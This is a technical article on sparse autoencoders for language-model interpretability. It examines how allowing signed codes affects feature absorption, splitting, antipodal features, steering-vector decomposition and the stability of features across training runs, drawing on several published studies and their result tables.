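Violations increase with distance from layer 8, but the count depends heavily on a few latents. At layer 6, 18 of the 22 pairs share the same broader latent. At layer 8, this latent is active on 6% to 38% of tokens near the start of a text. At layer 6, it is active on all of them, so it is active whenever any latent that responds only to early tokens is active.

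The SAE also passed the pairwise test on English Wikipedia, but not on German or French Wikipedia or on computer code. In the French and German text, latents for foreign words within English became active almost everywhere, and latents for English grammar were active only alongside them. In Python code, a latent that responds to islands and beaches in ordinary text responded to nested indentation instead, and was active only alongside a latent for stray spaces. These hierarchies were therefore absent from the training data. A violation is a sign that a latent's label may no longer apply, and checking for one takes little compute. On code, the test on reconstruction errors gave a similar sign.

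### Which assumption does the work?

The labrador calculation gives the same result without the sign constraint. The dog code falls from 1 to 0 and would stop there even if codes could be negative, because its absolute value would grow again below 0.

The absorbed dictionary has a lower loss than the separate one because of the L1 penalty. Without the penalty, both dictionaries reconstruct the data exactly and have the same loss, so nonnegativity alone favors neither.

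Nonnegativity matters when the hierarchy has exceptions. Suppose one token refers to Labrador, the region of Canada, and activates the labrador latent but not the dog latent. The change described above would give that token a dog code of −ε. A nonnegative dictionary can avoid the negative code only by raising the dog code by ε on every token and moving the bias to compensate. If labradors make up 2% of tokens and the atoms are perpendicular, this adds about 50 times as much to the sparsity penalty as the change removes. With signed codes, the dog code can be −ε on that one token, which adds ε to the penalty there and nothing on other tokens.

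Gribonval and Schnass (2009), in *Dictionary Identification*, worked out the corresponding condition for signed codes. They asked when the true dictionary is a local minimum of the total L1 among exact reconstructions. For two latents, their necessary condition becomes

|Σ_on sign(z_d) z_j − cos θ Σ_all |z_j|| ≤ Σ_off |z_j|

where "on" and "off" refer to the tokens on which latent d is active or inactive. For a strict hierarchy with positive codes, the right side is zero and the left side is (1 − cos θ) times the total labrador code. The pair fails unless the atoms coincide, exactly as under the nonnegativity constraint.

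The two conditions differ for hierarchies with exceptions. With perpendicular atoms and positive sources, the signed condition fails when more than half of the total labrador code falls on dog tokens, while the nonnegative condition can hold even if only one token is an exception. In theory, removing the sign constraint therefore makes absorption more likely. Nonnegativity probably protects less against absorption in a real SAE, which can lower its L1 penalty by reconstructing a few rare exceptions badly.

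Signed codes preserve one kind of hierarchy. Suppose that most dogs are medium-sized, and that equal numbers are large (1, 1) and small (1, −1). A nonnegative dictionary with latents for "dog", "large" and "small" contains two strict hierarchies, so both size latents absorb part of the dog direction. A signed dictionary can use one latent for "dog" and another for size. Shifting some of the dog code into the size latent would lower the L1 for large dogs as much as it would raise it for small ones, so there is no first-order gain. This holds only while the dictionary has no spare latent, because a new atom at (0.71, 0.71) would reduce the L1 of a large dog from 2 to 1.41, whether or not codes can be negative.

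Splitting depends even less on the sign constraint. Mutually exclusive categories satisfy the signed condition at any angle, so a dictionary that has already split is stable with signed codes too. A signed latent could merge two subtypes only if they lay in opposite directions from the bias, but subtypes of one concept usually point in similar directions. *C2R* (Jin, Wang et al., 2026) cites earlier work that found high cosine similarity between split latents and the broader latent they came from.

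Jin and colleagues also prove that both L1 and TopK favour splitting and absorption over separate latents for the broad and narrow concepts. Under TopK, representing a labrador takes two active latents if the concepts are separate but only one after absorption, so the other can represent something else. This argument does not depend on the sign of the codes either.

### Absorption scores with signed codes

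Two groups have measured absorption in signed AbsTopK SAEs. Both used a first-letter test from *A is for Absorption* (2024), by Chanin and colleagues. A linear classifier first finds the direction for, say, "starts with S" in the model's activations. The test then looks for tokens on which the classifier succeeds but the SAE's main latents for that letter fail, while another latent supplies the missing direction. Zhu and colleagues report these absorption scores, where lower is better:

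| Model and layer | AbsTopK (signed) | TopK (nonnegative) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 12 | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 14 | 0.30 | 0.32 |
| Pythia-70M, layer 3 | 0.46 | 0.53 |
| Pythia-70M, layer 4 | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| GPT-2 small, layer 6 | 0.34 | 0.37 |
| GPT-2 small, layer 8 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Qwen3-4B, layer 18 | 0.21 | 0.23 |
| Qwen3-4B, layer 20 | 0.20 | 0.23 |

The signed SAE has the lower score in six of the eight layers, but the average difference is only about 0.02. Training runs can easily differ by that much. When Jin and colleagues trained a BatchTopK SAE five times, the 95% confidence interval for its average absorption score was 0.191 ± 0.024.

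Jin and colleagues found a much larger difference on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with a score of 0.141 for AbsTopK and 0.268 for TopK. This is the one layer where Zhu and colleagues found the signed SAE to be worse. Jin and colleagues' SAEs had 65,536 latents, with 100 active at a time, while Zhu and colleagues' had about 37,000, with 230 active. The test may favour signed codes. As Zhu and colleagues describe it, the test counts a latent as taking over only if its atom has a positive cosine with the classifier's direction. A latent with a negative weight and an atom pointing the other way would supply the same information but would not be counted.

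Absorption therefore ranged from slightly higher to about half as high when the sign constraint was removed. Splitting did not change in the one available comparison, where identifying a first letter took an average of 1.35 latents in both SAEs.

Other changes to the training objective reduced absorption more while keeping codes nonnegative. In the repeated runs on Gemma, Matryoshka SAEs had an absorption score of 0.036, compared with 0.191 for BatchTopK. Their smaller nested dictionaries must reconstruct activations without the later, often narrower latents, so training favors broad latents that fire wherever their feature is present. According to Jin and colleagues, this somewhat reduces reconstruction quality.

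Jin and colleagues' method, C²R, instead penalizes pairs of latents with similar atoms. For each latent in a pair, it takes the square root of the sum of its squared codes across a batch of tokens, then adds the two results. Suppose a batch contains 100 dogs, ten of them labradors, with the activations used above. Absorption lowers the total L1 from 110 to about 104 but raises the C²R penalty from 13.2 to 14.0, so C²R discourages the absorption that L1 encourages. Adding the penalty to the nonnegative TopK SAE reduced its absorption score from 0.268 to 0.075, which is lower than the signed SAE's score both without the penalty (0.141) and with it (0.085).

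## What changes when features may take negative values?

AbsTopK, the signed SAE from the absorption tests, keeps the k entries of the code with the largest magnitude, whatever their sign. Zhu and colleagues, who presented it at ICLR 2026, wanted a single latent to be able to represent a contrast such as male and female. They illustrate this with a latent that is positive on "man" and negative on "woman" in pairs of sentences that differ only in that word.

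Signed SAEs could do better on benchmarks without having many latents like this one, so performance and meaning need separate evidence.

### AbsTopK and TopK at equal width

Zhu and colleagues trained AbsTopK, TopK and JumpReLU SAEs on the eight layers of four language models used in the absorption tests. Every SAE had 16 latents for each entry of the activation, and k was about a tenth of the number of entries. AbsTopK and TopK differ only in the sign constraint, so comparing them best isolates its effect. AbsTopK had the lower reconstruction error at most sparsity levels, and replacing the original activations with its reconstructions usually harmed the models' predictions less.

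The team also tested how useful the latents are for classifying text and for changing a model's behaviour. The scores below are averages over eight layers, and higher is better.

| Test | AbsTopK | TopK | Layers where AbsTopK scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlearning: remove hazardous biology knowledge and keep the rest | 0.85 | 0.82 | 7 of 8 |
| Spurious correlations: stop a classifier of professions from relying on gender | 0.25 | 0.19 | 8 of 8 |
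| Targeted perturbation: disrupt the classifier for one class and no other | 0.32 | 0.26 | 8 of 8 |
| RAVEL: change one fact about a thing and leave its other facts alone | 0.69 | 0.67 | 6 of 8 |
| Sparse probing: classify texts from a few latents | 0.68 | 0.66 | 6 of 8 |

AbsTopK gains most on the spurious correlation and targeted perturbation tests, where the researchers ablate selected latents. If they ablate the same number in both SAEs, signed codes have a built-in advantage, because ablating one signed latent removes both directions along its line. *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* left both tests out of its evaluation because a 2026 audit had questioned their reliability. The differences on the other tests are small, and Zhu and colleagues' table has no error bars.

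To test steering, they pushed Gemma and Qwen towards safer answers, then measured safety with HarmBench and general knowledge with MMLU. At layer 12 of Gemma, AbsTopK raised the HarmBench score from 19.0 to 70.2 and lowered MMLU from 52.2 to 51.3. TopK raised HarmBench almost as much, to 69.8, but lowered MMLU further, to 49.1. The supervised difference-in-means method, which needs labelled examples, scored 70.8 on HarmBench and 51.0 on MMLU. Across the four layers tested, AbsTopK beat difference-in-means on HarmBench at one layer and matched or slightly beat it on MMLU at all four.

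Nonnegative codes also allow steering in both directions, because a researcher can set a latent to a negative value by hand, as the unlearning test does. The nonnegativity constraint can change steering results only through the atoms that training produces and the latents that researchers then select.

### What equal width leaves out

A signed atom covers two rays, one on each side of the bias, while a nonnegative atom covers one. To see how much this matters, take an AbsTopK encoder whose entries before selection are (3, 0.4, −2), and write their opposites after them:

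(3, 0.4, −2, −3, −0.4, 2)

Ordinary TopK with k = 2 now keeps the 3 at the front and the 2 at the end. If the sixth atom is the opposite of the third, the reconstruction is the same as AbsTopK's. An AbsTopK SAE with m latents therefore computes the same function as a TopK SAE with 2m latents in which every latent has an exact opposite.

The signed dictionaries for Gemma have about 37,000 atoms but about 74,000 rays. Comparing SAEs of equal width is fair for someone with a fixed parameter budget, but less fair as a test of whether the model has signed sources, because the additional rays could lower the reconstruction error even if every source is one-sided. A TopK SAE of twice the width would have as many rays and could place each of them freely. Zhu and colleagues used the same width for every SAE, so their results cannot show whether any reduction in error comes from signed sources or from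 the additional rays.

*Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* gives a formula for the width that a signed dictionary should need. Suppose a nonnegative SAE uses H latents for H features, and a share p of those features come in pairs with directions d and −d. A signed SAE needs one latent per pair and one for each remaining feature:

pH/2 + (1 − p)H = H(1 − p/2)

If a fraction p = 0.2 of 10,000 features have opposites, there are 1,000 pairs and 8,000 single features, so 9,000 signed latents are enough. Halving the width requires every feature to have an opposite (p = 1).

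The formula assumes that the paired directions are exactly opposite, that the two features never occur together, and that training finds the pairing. The features need not be related in meaning, so two unrelated features with opposite directions count as a pair just as "hot" and "cold" do.

In the paper's parameter count, each signed latent needs three more parameters than a nonnegative one, a small addition to an atom with 2,048 entries. The signed SAE has fewer parameters in total when (1 − p/2)(2048 + 3) < 2048, which is true for p above about 0.3%.

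### A signed SAE at half the width

The SAE in that paper extends the Gated SAE, a nonnegative design that separates the decision whether a latent is active from the estimate of how strong it is. The new activation function, called Bi-Jump-ReLU, makes both decisions on two sides. It first projects the activation onto the latent's atom and then computes a gate value:

t = d·(x − b), π = αt + β

The code is

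- ReLU(g₊t + c), if π > δ₊
- −ReLU(−g₋t + c), if π < −δ₋
- 0, otherwise.

Training adjusts the thresholds δ₊ and δ₋, the gains g₊ and g₋, and the remaining constants for each latent. With both thresholds and all multipliers at 1 and the offsets at 0, projections of 3, 0.4 and −2 become 3, 0 and −2. The thresholds set small projections to zero without shrinking the others, whereas an L1 penalty would shrink those too. Separate settings for positive and negative values turned out to be unnecessary. On the MLP output of Pythia-1B, a version with one threshold and one gain per latent explained 71.9% of the variance, compared with 71.7% for the full version.

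A simulation tested the case where p really is 1. It had 128 signed sources in a space of 512 dimensions, each nonzero on 5% of inputs and positive in 70% of those cases. The signed SAE with 128 latents had a reconstruction error of 0.00996, the same as a Gated SAE with 256. A Gated SAE with 128 latents had too few to represent both sides of every source. Its error was 0.01298, and it hardly represented the negative sides, which were rarer.

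A harder simulation placed 16 antipodal pairs of features in a plane and checked how many pairs had a single signed latent that tracked both members. Such latents depended on only one pair being active at a time, and when two or more were active, fewer than 5% of pairs had one. The feature directions in this plane are far more crowded than those in a language model, but real activations also contain many features at once.

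The main experiment used activations from the middle layers of Pythia-1B and SmolLM3-3B. These came from the MLP output, the attention output (attention moves information between tokens) and the residual stream, with three training runs for each setting. The table compares the signed SAE with 16,384 latents to Gated SAEs of the same width and twice the width, at about 64 active latents per token. R² is the share of variance explained, and dead latents are those that have stopped activating.

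| Activations | R², against double width | Dead latents, against double width | R², against same width | Dead latents, against same width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, MLP output | +0.016 | −73.5 points | +0.017 | −47.6 points |
| Pythia, attention output | −0.008 | −34.9 | −0.008 | −26.2 |
| Pythia, residual stream | +0.0005 | −54.3 | +0.0001 | −1.9 |
| SmolLM3, MLP output | +0.022 | −82.0 | +0.013 | −51.8 |
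| SmolLM3, attention output | −0.007 | −62.2 | −0.006 | −56.8 |
| SmolLM3, residual stream | −0.001 | −41.3 | −0.002 | +10.2 |

The signed SAE reconstructs MLP outputs better than either Gated SAE, although it has half as many latents as one of them. It does slightly worse on attention outputs, and its deficit against the wider Gated SAE grows to 0.011 for Pythia and 0.025 for SmolLM3 when more latents are active. On SmolLM3's residual stream, the Gated SAE of the same width reconstructs better and has fewer dead latents.

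Most latents in the wide Gated SAEs were dead, so the results don't show that one signed latent can replace two nonnegative ones. On SmolLM3's MLP output, about 82% of the 32,768 Gated latents were dead, which leaves roughly 5,900, while nearly all of the 16,384 signed latents were alive. By the same calculation, the signed SAE had more live latents than the Gated SAE for five of the six kinds of activations, despite being half as wide. The experiment shows that the signed SAE makes better use of its dictionary, which matters in practice, but it cannot confirm the width formula.

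Nor does all of the advantage come from the sign. At full width on Pythia's MLP output, the signed SAE had an R² of 0.741 and the Gated SAE 0.711. When the researchers started the signed SAE's thresholds at 0.001 instead of 0.1, its R² fell to 0.715, so most of the gain depended on how training began. The paper also tuned these starting values separately for different kinds of activations. AbsTopK had no dead latents in this comparison, but its R² was only 0.666, below that of the nonnegative Gated SAE. (It used a different kind of encoder and a fixed number of active latents, so this is a comparison of complete methods.)

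The full-width signed SAE also failed badly on one kind of activation, SmolLM3's residual stream. Its average R² there was −0.006 at about 64 active latents, no better than predicting the mean every time, and the worst run reached −4.3. Runs typically became unstable within a few steps of when the thresholds began to learn. Half-width pilot runs became unstable too, so width was not the only cause. The stable runs differed from the collapsed ones in using a procedure that resets the thresholds of dead latents. None of the runs with these resets collapsed, although a few at full width degraded. The Gated SAE was stable without resets.

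### Do the two sides mean opposite things?

Many of these signed latents were active in both directions, with the share ranging from 8% on SmolLM3's residual stream to 77% on its MLP output for the half-width SAE. With AbsTopK, nearly every latent was active in both directions on both MLP outputs and the residual stream. If the two sides of a latent were always opposites, language models would have a very large number of signed sources.

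*Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* checked this with a blinded audit of 150 latents that were active on both sides, 25 for each kind of activation in the table. For each side of a latent, the researchers collected 12 passages, eight from the strongest activations and four chosen at random. They marked the relevant token but hid the activation's sign and strength. Two language models independently described both sets of passages and classified them as opposites, from the same domain but not opposites, unrelated, or indeterminate.

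| Pairs of passage sets | Judged unrelated |
|---|---|
| Two sides of a latent in the new signed SAE | 64% |
| Two sides of an AbsTopK latent | 59% |
| Two nearly antipodal latents in a Gated SAE | 63% |
| Sides taken from different latents at random | 65% |

The judges agreed on a verdict for 135 of the 150 latents and called only two of them (1.5%) opposites. They called none of the random pairs opposites, but the difference is too small to distinguish from chance. One of the two was a latent in Pythia's residual stream with plural nouns for concrete, countable things on one side and abstract plural nouns on the other.

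The judges could recognize opposites, since both correctly labelled all four clear examples that the researchers had planted. But agreement between the judges was only moderate (a kappa of 0.50, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance). When both sets came from the same side of one latent, the judges found a connection in only 75% of cases. Both judges could make at least partial sense of both sides in only 36% of the signed latents. Some real opposites may have gone unnoticed because one side was hard to describe, so the true figure could be above 1.5%, but there is still little reason to expect opposites as a rule.

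In the Gated SAE, the judges found pairs of nonnegative latents with nearly opposite atoms unrelated about as often as random pairs. Such an antipodal pair is therefore weak evidence that the SAE has split a signed concept in two, and this applies equally to ordinary SAEs.

Selected examples can easily give the opposite impression. The same paper describes a latent in SmolLM3 that is positive at the ends of clauses in expository text and negative in the middle of someone's dialogue. Few people would have predicted the negative side from the positive one, though it is possible to read the two as a contrast. The "man" and "woman" latent is much more convincing, but it is a single example that Zhu and colleagues chose to illustrate the idea.

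### What happens when a signed latent changes sign

The paper also edited 146 of the audited latents directly. For 12 new passages per latent, the researchers moved its value step by step from strongly negative to strongly positive, leaving the rest of the activation unchanged. They recorded how the log-probability of every possible next token changed. Their score is the correlation between the changes at the two extremes, with its sign reversed, so a score of 1 means the positive and negative edits have exactly opposite effects.

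The average score was 0.83 for the new signed SAE and ranged from 0.83 to 0.99 for AbsTopK. Edits of the same size in random directions scored between −0.35 and −0.49, because moving either way damaged the model's predictions similarly. For antipodal pairs in the Gated SAE, the researchers raised one latent and then the other, which scored between −0.38 and −0.71. They conclude that raising and lowering a signed latent has opposite effects, while raising each latent of a nonnegative pair in turn does not.

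The first half of this conclusion is well supported, but it could also hold for a latent whose positive and negative sides are unrelated. Suppose a latent is positive for cats and negative for taxes. Adding its atom could make "purr" more likely and "refund" less likely, and subtracting it could do the reverse. The score would be high even though cats and taxes are not opposites.

If two atoms are exact opposites, raising the second latent by some amount changes the activation exactly as lowering the first by that amount would. Edits to such a pair would therefore be identical to edits to a signed latent and would get the same score. The Gated SAE's poor result must come from pairs that were only roughly opposite or from edits of different sizes, so it does not show that nonnegative codes prevent two-way control along a line.

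### Why unrelated features end up on one line

A network can have a good reason to put unrelated features in opposite positions. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied a small network that squeezes many nonnegative sources x into fewer dimensions and then tries to recover them:

h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Suppose a network represents two nonnegative sources in one dimension h, with W = (1, −1) and b = 0. If only the first source is present, with a value of 0.8, then h is 0.8 and the output before the ReLU is (0.8, −0.8). The ReLU sets the false −0.8 to zero, so the recovery is perfect. If only the second source is present, h is negative and the ReLU removes the false value for the first source instead. The network makes an error only when both are present. For example, values of 0.8 and 0.5 give h = 0.3 and an output of (0.3, 0). If the sources are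 independent and each occurs on 5% of inputs, both occur on only 0.25%.

Elhage and colleagues trained such networks with 20 sources and five dimensions. When the sources were usually present, the network stored the five most important ones and dropped the others. As the sources became sparser, the network stored more of them. It first arranged them in antipodal pairs, although nothing in the data made the paired sources opposites, and later used other arrangements.

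Two sources can be stored as an antipodal pair even if neither is rare, provided that they exclude each other. *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models* describes a network with two dimensions whose inputs always combine one of two colours with one of two shapes. Each colour and each shape is present half of the time, yet the network stores the two colours as one antipodal pair and the two shapes as another.

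SAEs trained on this network's activations usually had a latent for each combination of colour and shape instead of one for each source. The theory for the four corners predicts such mixtures under an L1 penalty, whether or not codes can be negative. When 75% of the inputs showed a single source, the SAEs recovered the sources more often, but not always.

Real features are often correlated, which can change how a network arranges them. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained similar networks on 12 sources whose correlations run around a circle, like those between months. Networks with six to ten dimensions arranged the sources in antipodal pairs, while those with fewer than six placed them around a circle, so that neighbouring sources helped to reconstruct each other.

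They then used real text, where each source recorded whether a particular word, out of 10,000, appeared in a passage. Words with related meanings formed clusters, so that "December" helps reconstruct "Christmas". This happened especially when the network had few dimensions or was trained with weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Weight decay favours clustering because keeping d sources apart with a ReLU requires a total squared weight of about d, while projecting them onto m shared dimensions requires only m. Language models are usually trained with weight decay too, so many of their features may lie near related ones rather than opposite unrelated ones. The toy models show how unrelated antipodal features can arise, but not how common they are.

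A signed SAE can also merge features that the model does not store in opposite positions. Suppose two features of equal strength never occur together, and their directions have length 1 and a cosine c of zero or less. According to the calculation in *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, the best single atom for both loses a share of their squared length equal to

(1 + c)/2

The loss is zero for exact opposites, 25% at an angle of 120° and 50% for perpendicular directions. Training should not lead to a 50% loss when an SAE has plenty of latents, but it may when latents are scarce and the alternative is to leave one feature out entirely. The high share of unrelated sides in the audit could therefore come from the model's own arrangement of features or from a shortage of latents, and the judges' verdicts don't distinguish between these explanations.

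### Atoms that match a feature but never activate for it

Antipodal storage also makes nonnegative SAEs harder to evaluate. Researchers often check an SAE by comparing a known direction with every atom and taking the largest absolute cosine similarity. This ignores the sign, so an atom that points in exactly the opposite direction counts as a perfect match.

*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) tests how informative such matches are. Bal trained a toy network like the one Elhage and colleagues used, with 32 independent sources and eight dimensions. The network represented 22 of the sources well. Bal then trained a TopK SAE with 128 latents, four of them active at a time, and each of the 22 sources had a matching atom with an absolute cosine of at least 0.90.

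Two of these 22 matches, with cosines of −0.9997 and −0.9998, were useless for detecting the source. The matching latent was never active across 500 inputs that contained only that source. In both cases, the same atom also matched another source with a positive cosine, and the latent was active whenever the other source was present. The two sources formed an antipodal pair in the network. In a second SAE with 13 active latents, 18 sources passed the test, and three more matches failed for the same reason.

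Setting one of these latents to zero had no effect on the source it supposedly represented, because its value was already zero. The atom was still very effective for steering. When Bal set the latent to a negative value, the output for that source rose by 143 to 310 times the average change in the other outputs. Someone could therefore control a feature with a latent that stays at zero when the feature is present.

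Bal interprets this as one atom representing two sources at opposite ends of a line, but his matching rule cannot establish that. A nonnegative code can reconstruct the source opposite that atom only with atoms that point toward the source, and with 128 atoms for 22 sources, the SAE had room for one. If that atom had a cosine of 0.999, the rule would have chosen the one at −0.9997 instead. Either the SAE reconstructs the source badly, or the right atom exists and the matching rule missed it. Looking for the highest positive cosine would distinguish these two cases.

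Bal also tried the audit on a public SAE for GPT-2 small, using 83 concepts with eight positive and eight negative prompts each. Only seven concepts had an atom with an absolute cosine of at least 0.5, and one of those seven latents never activated on the positive prompts. Seven concepts are far too few to estimate how common the problem is. A single atom was the closest match for eight concepts, including astronomy, cryptography and law, with a positive cosine for some and a negative one for others. Bal leaves open whether this atom represents something real or whether his small prompt sets produced similar directions.

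In a signed SAE, the inactive latents in the toy network could have represented the second source with negative values. But one latent would then represent two sources that are independent by construction. Two nonnegative latents describe this network better, even though they cannot undo the cancellation when both sources are present.

### One variable or two?

Activations that extend in both directions along a line can come from one signed source or from two one-sided sources pointing in opposite directions. If the two one-sided sources never occur together, both cases produce the same activations, and reconstruction error cannot distinguish them. Whichever case is true, a nonnegative SAE represents the activations with two features and a signed SAE represents them with one.

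The nonnegativity constraint does split some real variables into pairs of latents. The dense antipodal pairs that Dorrell cites, which disappear under AbsTopK, include latents for a token's position in a text, which is a single quantity. But the audit found that for the less active latents that make up most of a dictionary, removing the constraint often joins features with no apparent connection. A reader who labels such a signed latent from its positive side will be wrong about what a negative value means.

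Much of this damage is reversible. A signed latent is equivalent to two nonnegative latents with opposite atoms, so one can label its two sides separately and decide afterwards whether they belong together. One can also search a nonnegative dictionary for pairs of opposite atoms and test whether each pair tracks a single quantity.

But relabelling does not correct the atom's direction. If two unrelated features lie 150° apart, a signed SAE that merges them learns an atom whose positive direction is 15° from one feature and whose negative direction is 15° from the other. The reconstruction loses about 7% of each feature's squared length, and steering with the atom is slightly off target in both directions. A nonnegative SAE with enough latents can give each feature its own direction.

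## Which conclusions about a model depend on the constraint?

The clearest case is interpreting steering vectors with SAEs. Researchers add a steering vector to a model's activations to change its behaviour. The vector is usually the difference between the average activations on prompts with and without the target behaviour. It lies in the same space as the activations, so researchers can pass it through an SAE's encoder to see which latents it activates.

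Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024), in *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?*, tested SAE decomposition on a steering vector for corrigibility, a model's willingness to let people correct or change it. They made two versions of each of 290 multiple-choice questions, one ending with the corrigible answer and one with the other answer. They recorded activations at the answer letter in layer 14 of Gemma 2 2B and used a Gemma Scope SAE with 16,384 latents. They found two problems with the decomposition, only one of which comes from the nonnegativity constraint.

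### What an SAE misses in a steering vector

A steering vector can reduce a feature as well as increase it. For corrigibility, 51.2% of the latents active on either version of the prompts were more active on the non-corrigible answers. An accurate decomposition needs negative weights for these latents, but the SAE gives them zero. Mayne and colleagues also tested seven behaviours, including sycophancy and refusal, and found that between 44 and 58 of the 100 latents whose activity differed most between the two sets of prompts had a negative difference, depending on the behaviour.

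One-sided features could also produce these counts, so the counts do not show that the model has signed sources. Suppose "cat" and "dog" are one-sided features, and one set of prompts is about cats and the other about dogs. The codes are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and their difference is (1, −1). Swapping the two sets reverses every sign, so we should expect roughly half the signs to be negative when the sets are balanced.

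When the constraint rules out a negative weight on one latent, the SAE can also give a misleading positive weight to another. Latent 14004 was strongly active on non-corrigible answers but not on corrigible ones, while latent 3517 was rarely active on either. The two have a cosine similarity of −0.82, so a vector that points away from latent 14004 points towards latent 3517, and the SAE activates latent 3517. If a steering vector were exactly opposite to latent 14004's direction, 0.82 units of latent 3517's direction would reconstruct 67% of the vector's squared length, so the reconstruction would be fairly good even though the interpretation was wrong.

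The other problem is that steering vectors differ from the activations the SAE was trained on. They are much shorter, and they lack the components that all activations share, which cancel in the subtraction. For instance, ordinary activations have a large negative projection on latent 4888, which an encoder bias of 86.2 offsets. Without the shared components, the bias alone activates the latent. Its value was 95.0 for the corrigibility vector and 89.1 for a vector of zeros. The same two latents were the most active for all seven steering vectors and for the zero vector. Lengthening the steering vector does not restore the missing components, and signed codes would not help either, since a signed encoder can have the same kind of bias.

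Mayne and colleagues propose decomposing the two activations first and subtracting the codes afterwards. The decoder bias then cancels:

x̂₊ − x̂₋ = W_dec(z₊ − z₋)

Both inputs are ordinary activations, and the entries of z₊ − z₋ can have either sign. However, this method introduces two reconstruction errors instead of one. Mayne and colleagues left testing it to future work, but the equation shows that a nonnegative SAE can use negative weights to describe a difference.

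Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, address the mismatch by training a small SAE on differences between activations. They pair each activation from one set with the most similar activation from the other and subtract. The SAE has 16 latents, about four of them active at a time, and no decoder bias. Its codes are still nonnegative, but a decrease in a feature can now have its own atom, which points away from that feature.

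In one test, Hiramatsu and colleagues used medical questions and general instructions as the two sets. They steered two models at two layers each and had a language model name the main concept that steering added to each answer. The average similarity between these concepts was 0.33 to 0.46 for single atoms and 0.14 to 0.21 for the whole steering vector. Part of this difference came from a filter that kept only relevant atoms with accurate descriptions. Singular value decomposition, which allows negative weights, gave 13 interpretable directions over the four settings, compared with 14 from the SAE. But it also forces the directions to be perpendicular and has no sparsity penalty, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of allowing negative weights.

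Another option is to keep the dictionary nonnegative and allow negative weights only when steering. *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery* (2026) builds interventions this way from the atoms of a TopK SAE. It cautions that a useful signed combination does not show that any single active latent represents one meaningful concept.

### Common conclusions under signed codes

Other conclusions drawn from SAEs raise the same question of whether they would hold if codes could be negative.

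| Conclusion | Does it survive signed codes? | What else affects it |
|---|---|---|
| "This layer has N features" | No, but merging opposites can at most halve N | Width, tiling, splitting, dead latents |
| "The model has separate features for X and its opposite" | Not if the two atoms lie on one line | Position of the bias |
| "There is no feature for X" | Sometimes not | Position of the bias, base rates, width |
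| "This dictionary is sparser than that one" | Yes, if both dictionaries have the same sign rule | Reconstruction quality, width |
| "These atoms have a negative cosine, so the features are opposed" | No, because the sign of a cosine becomes arbitrary | Crowding of unrelated features |
| "Different training runs find different features" | Yes | Type of sparsity penalty |
| "These latents make up the circuit" | Links that it includes often do, but omissions may not | Position of the bias |

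The sign constraint changes feature counts by a factor of two, which is small compared with the 256-fold difference in size between the narrowest and widest dictionaries that Bricken and colleagues trained. With or without the constraint, a count of latents describes the dictionary rather than the model.

**Opposites.** Separate latents for "hot" and "cold" can come from one signed source or two one-sided ones, and the angle between their atoms is weak evidence of which. If the bias is at the neutral point, splitting one line produces a cosine of −1, so a cosine of −0.2 is evidence of two directions, which would also require two latents in a signed dictionary. This inference fails when the bias is elsewhere. In the earlier example with the bias at "cold", the atoms for "large" and "small" are perpendicular, although the activations for large and small lie in opposite directions from neutral.

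**Missing features.** In the earlier example with 60% cold tokens and 40% hot ones, the nonnegative dictionary has no latent for "cold", and allowing signed codes with an L1 penalty doesn't add one. The penalty on a token is still its distance from the bias, so the best bias is still at "cold" and the signed latent is zero on cold tokens. Signed codes do help when the bias is neutral and the dictionary is too narrow to give the rarer side its own latent.

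**Sparsity.** At the same width and L0, a signed SAE has more possible activation patterns than a nonnegative one. There are about 2⁶⁰⁰ ways to choose 64 active latents out of 16,384. Letting each active latent take either sign multiplies this by 2⁶⁴, as would doubling the width. *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* measured how much of the loss increase from removing one MLP output in Pythia-1B was undone by each SAE's reconstruction. To undo 75% of the increase, the signed SAE needed about 50 active latents, while a nonnegative Gated SAE of twice the width needed about 59. This gap doesn't necessarily mean that the model's own concepts are sparser than the Gated SAE suggests, especially since 73% of the Gated SAE's latents were dead.

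**Circuits.** A circuit analysis traces how latents affect one another and the output. Many such analyses list only the latents that are active on a given prompt. Suppose that the model's score for the word "coat" contains −3 times the temperature, which is −1 for cold and 1 for hot. With the bias at cold, the temperature is z − 1, where z is the code of the "hot" latent, so its contribution is

−3(z − 1) = 3 − 3z

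On a cold token, z is zero, and the whole contribution of 3 comes from the bias. The circuit would contain no latent for temperature, even though the cold made "coat" more likely. If the bias were at neutral, either a "cold" latent or a negative value of a signed latent would account for the 3. Subtracting the codes of matched cold and hot prompts also reveals the difference, without retraining.

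### Disagreement between training runs

If two SAEs trained on the same activations learn different latents, the sign constraint is one possible cause. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2 that differed only in their random starting points. They counted a latent as reappearing in another run if that run had an atom with a cosine similarity to it of at least 0.7. On average, latents reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. About 52% were stable (reappearing in at least 95% of runs), and 10% were unstable (reappearing in at most 5%).

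Other types of SAE gave very different results at a similar L0:

| SAE | L0 | Unstable latents | Stable latents | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 0.3% | 81% | 83% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 3.4% | 62% | 88% |
| TopK | 64 | 9.8% | 52% | 89% |

All three have nonnegative codes, so the sign constraint cannot explain the differences between them. The type of sparsity penalty matters much more. Delisle and Tan likewise found that adding an L1 penalty to TopK made latents far more consistent. The ReLU SAE also explains less of the variance, so some of its stability may come from leaving out structure that the others represent. More training did not solve the problem for TopK, since about 8% of latents were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

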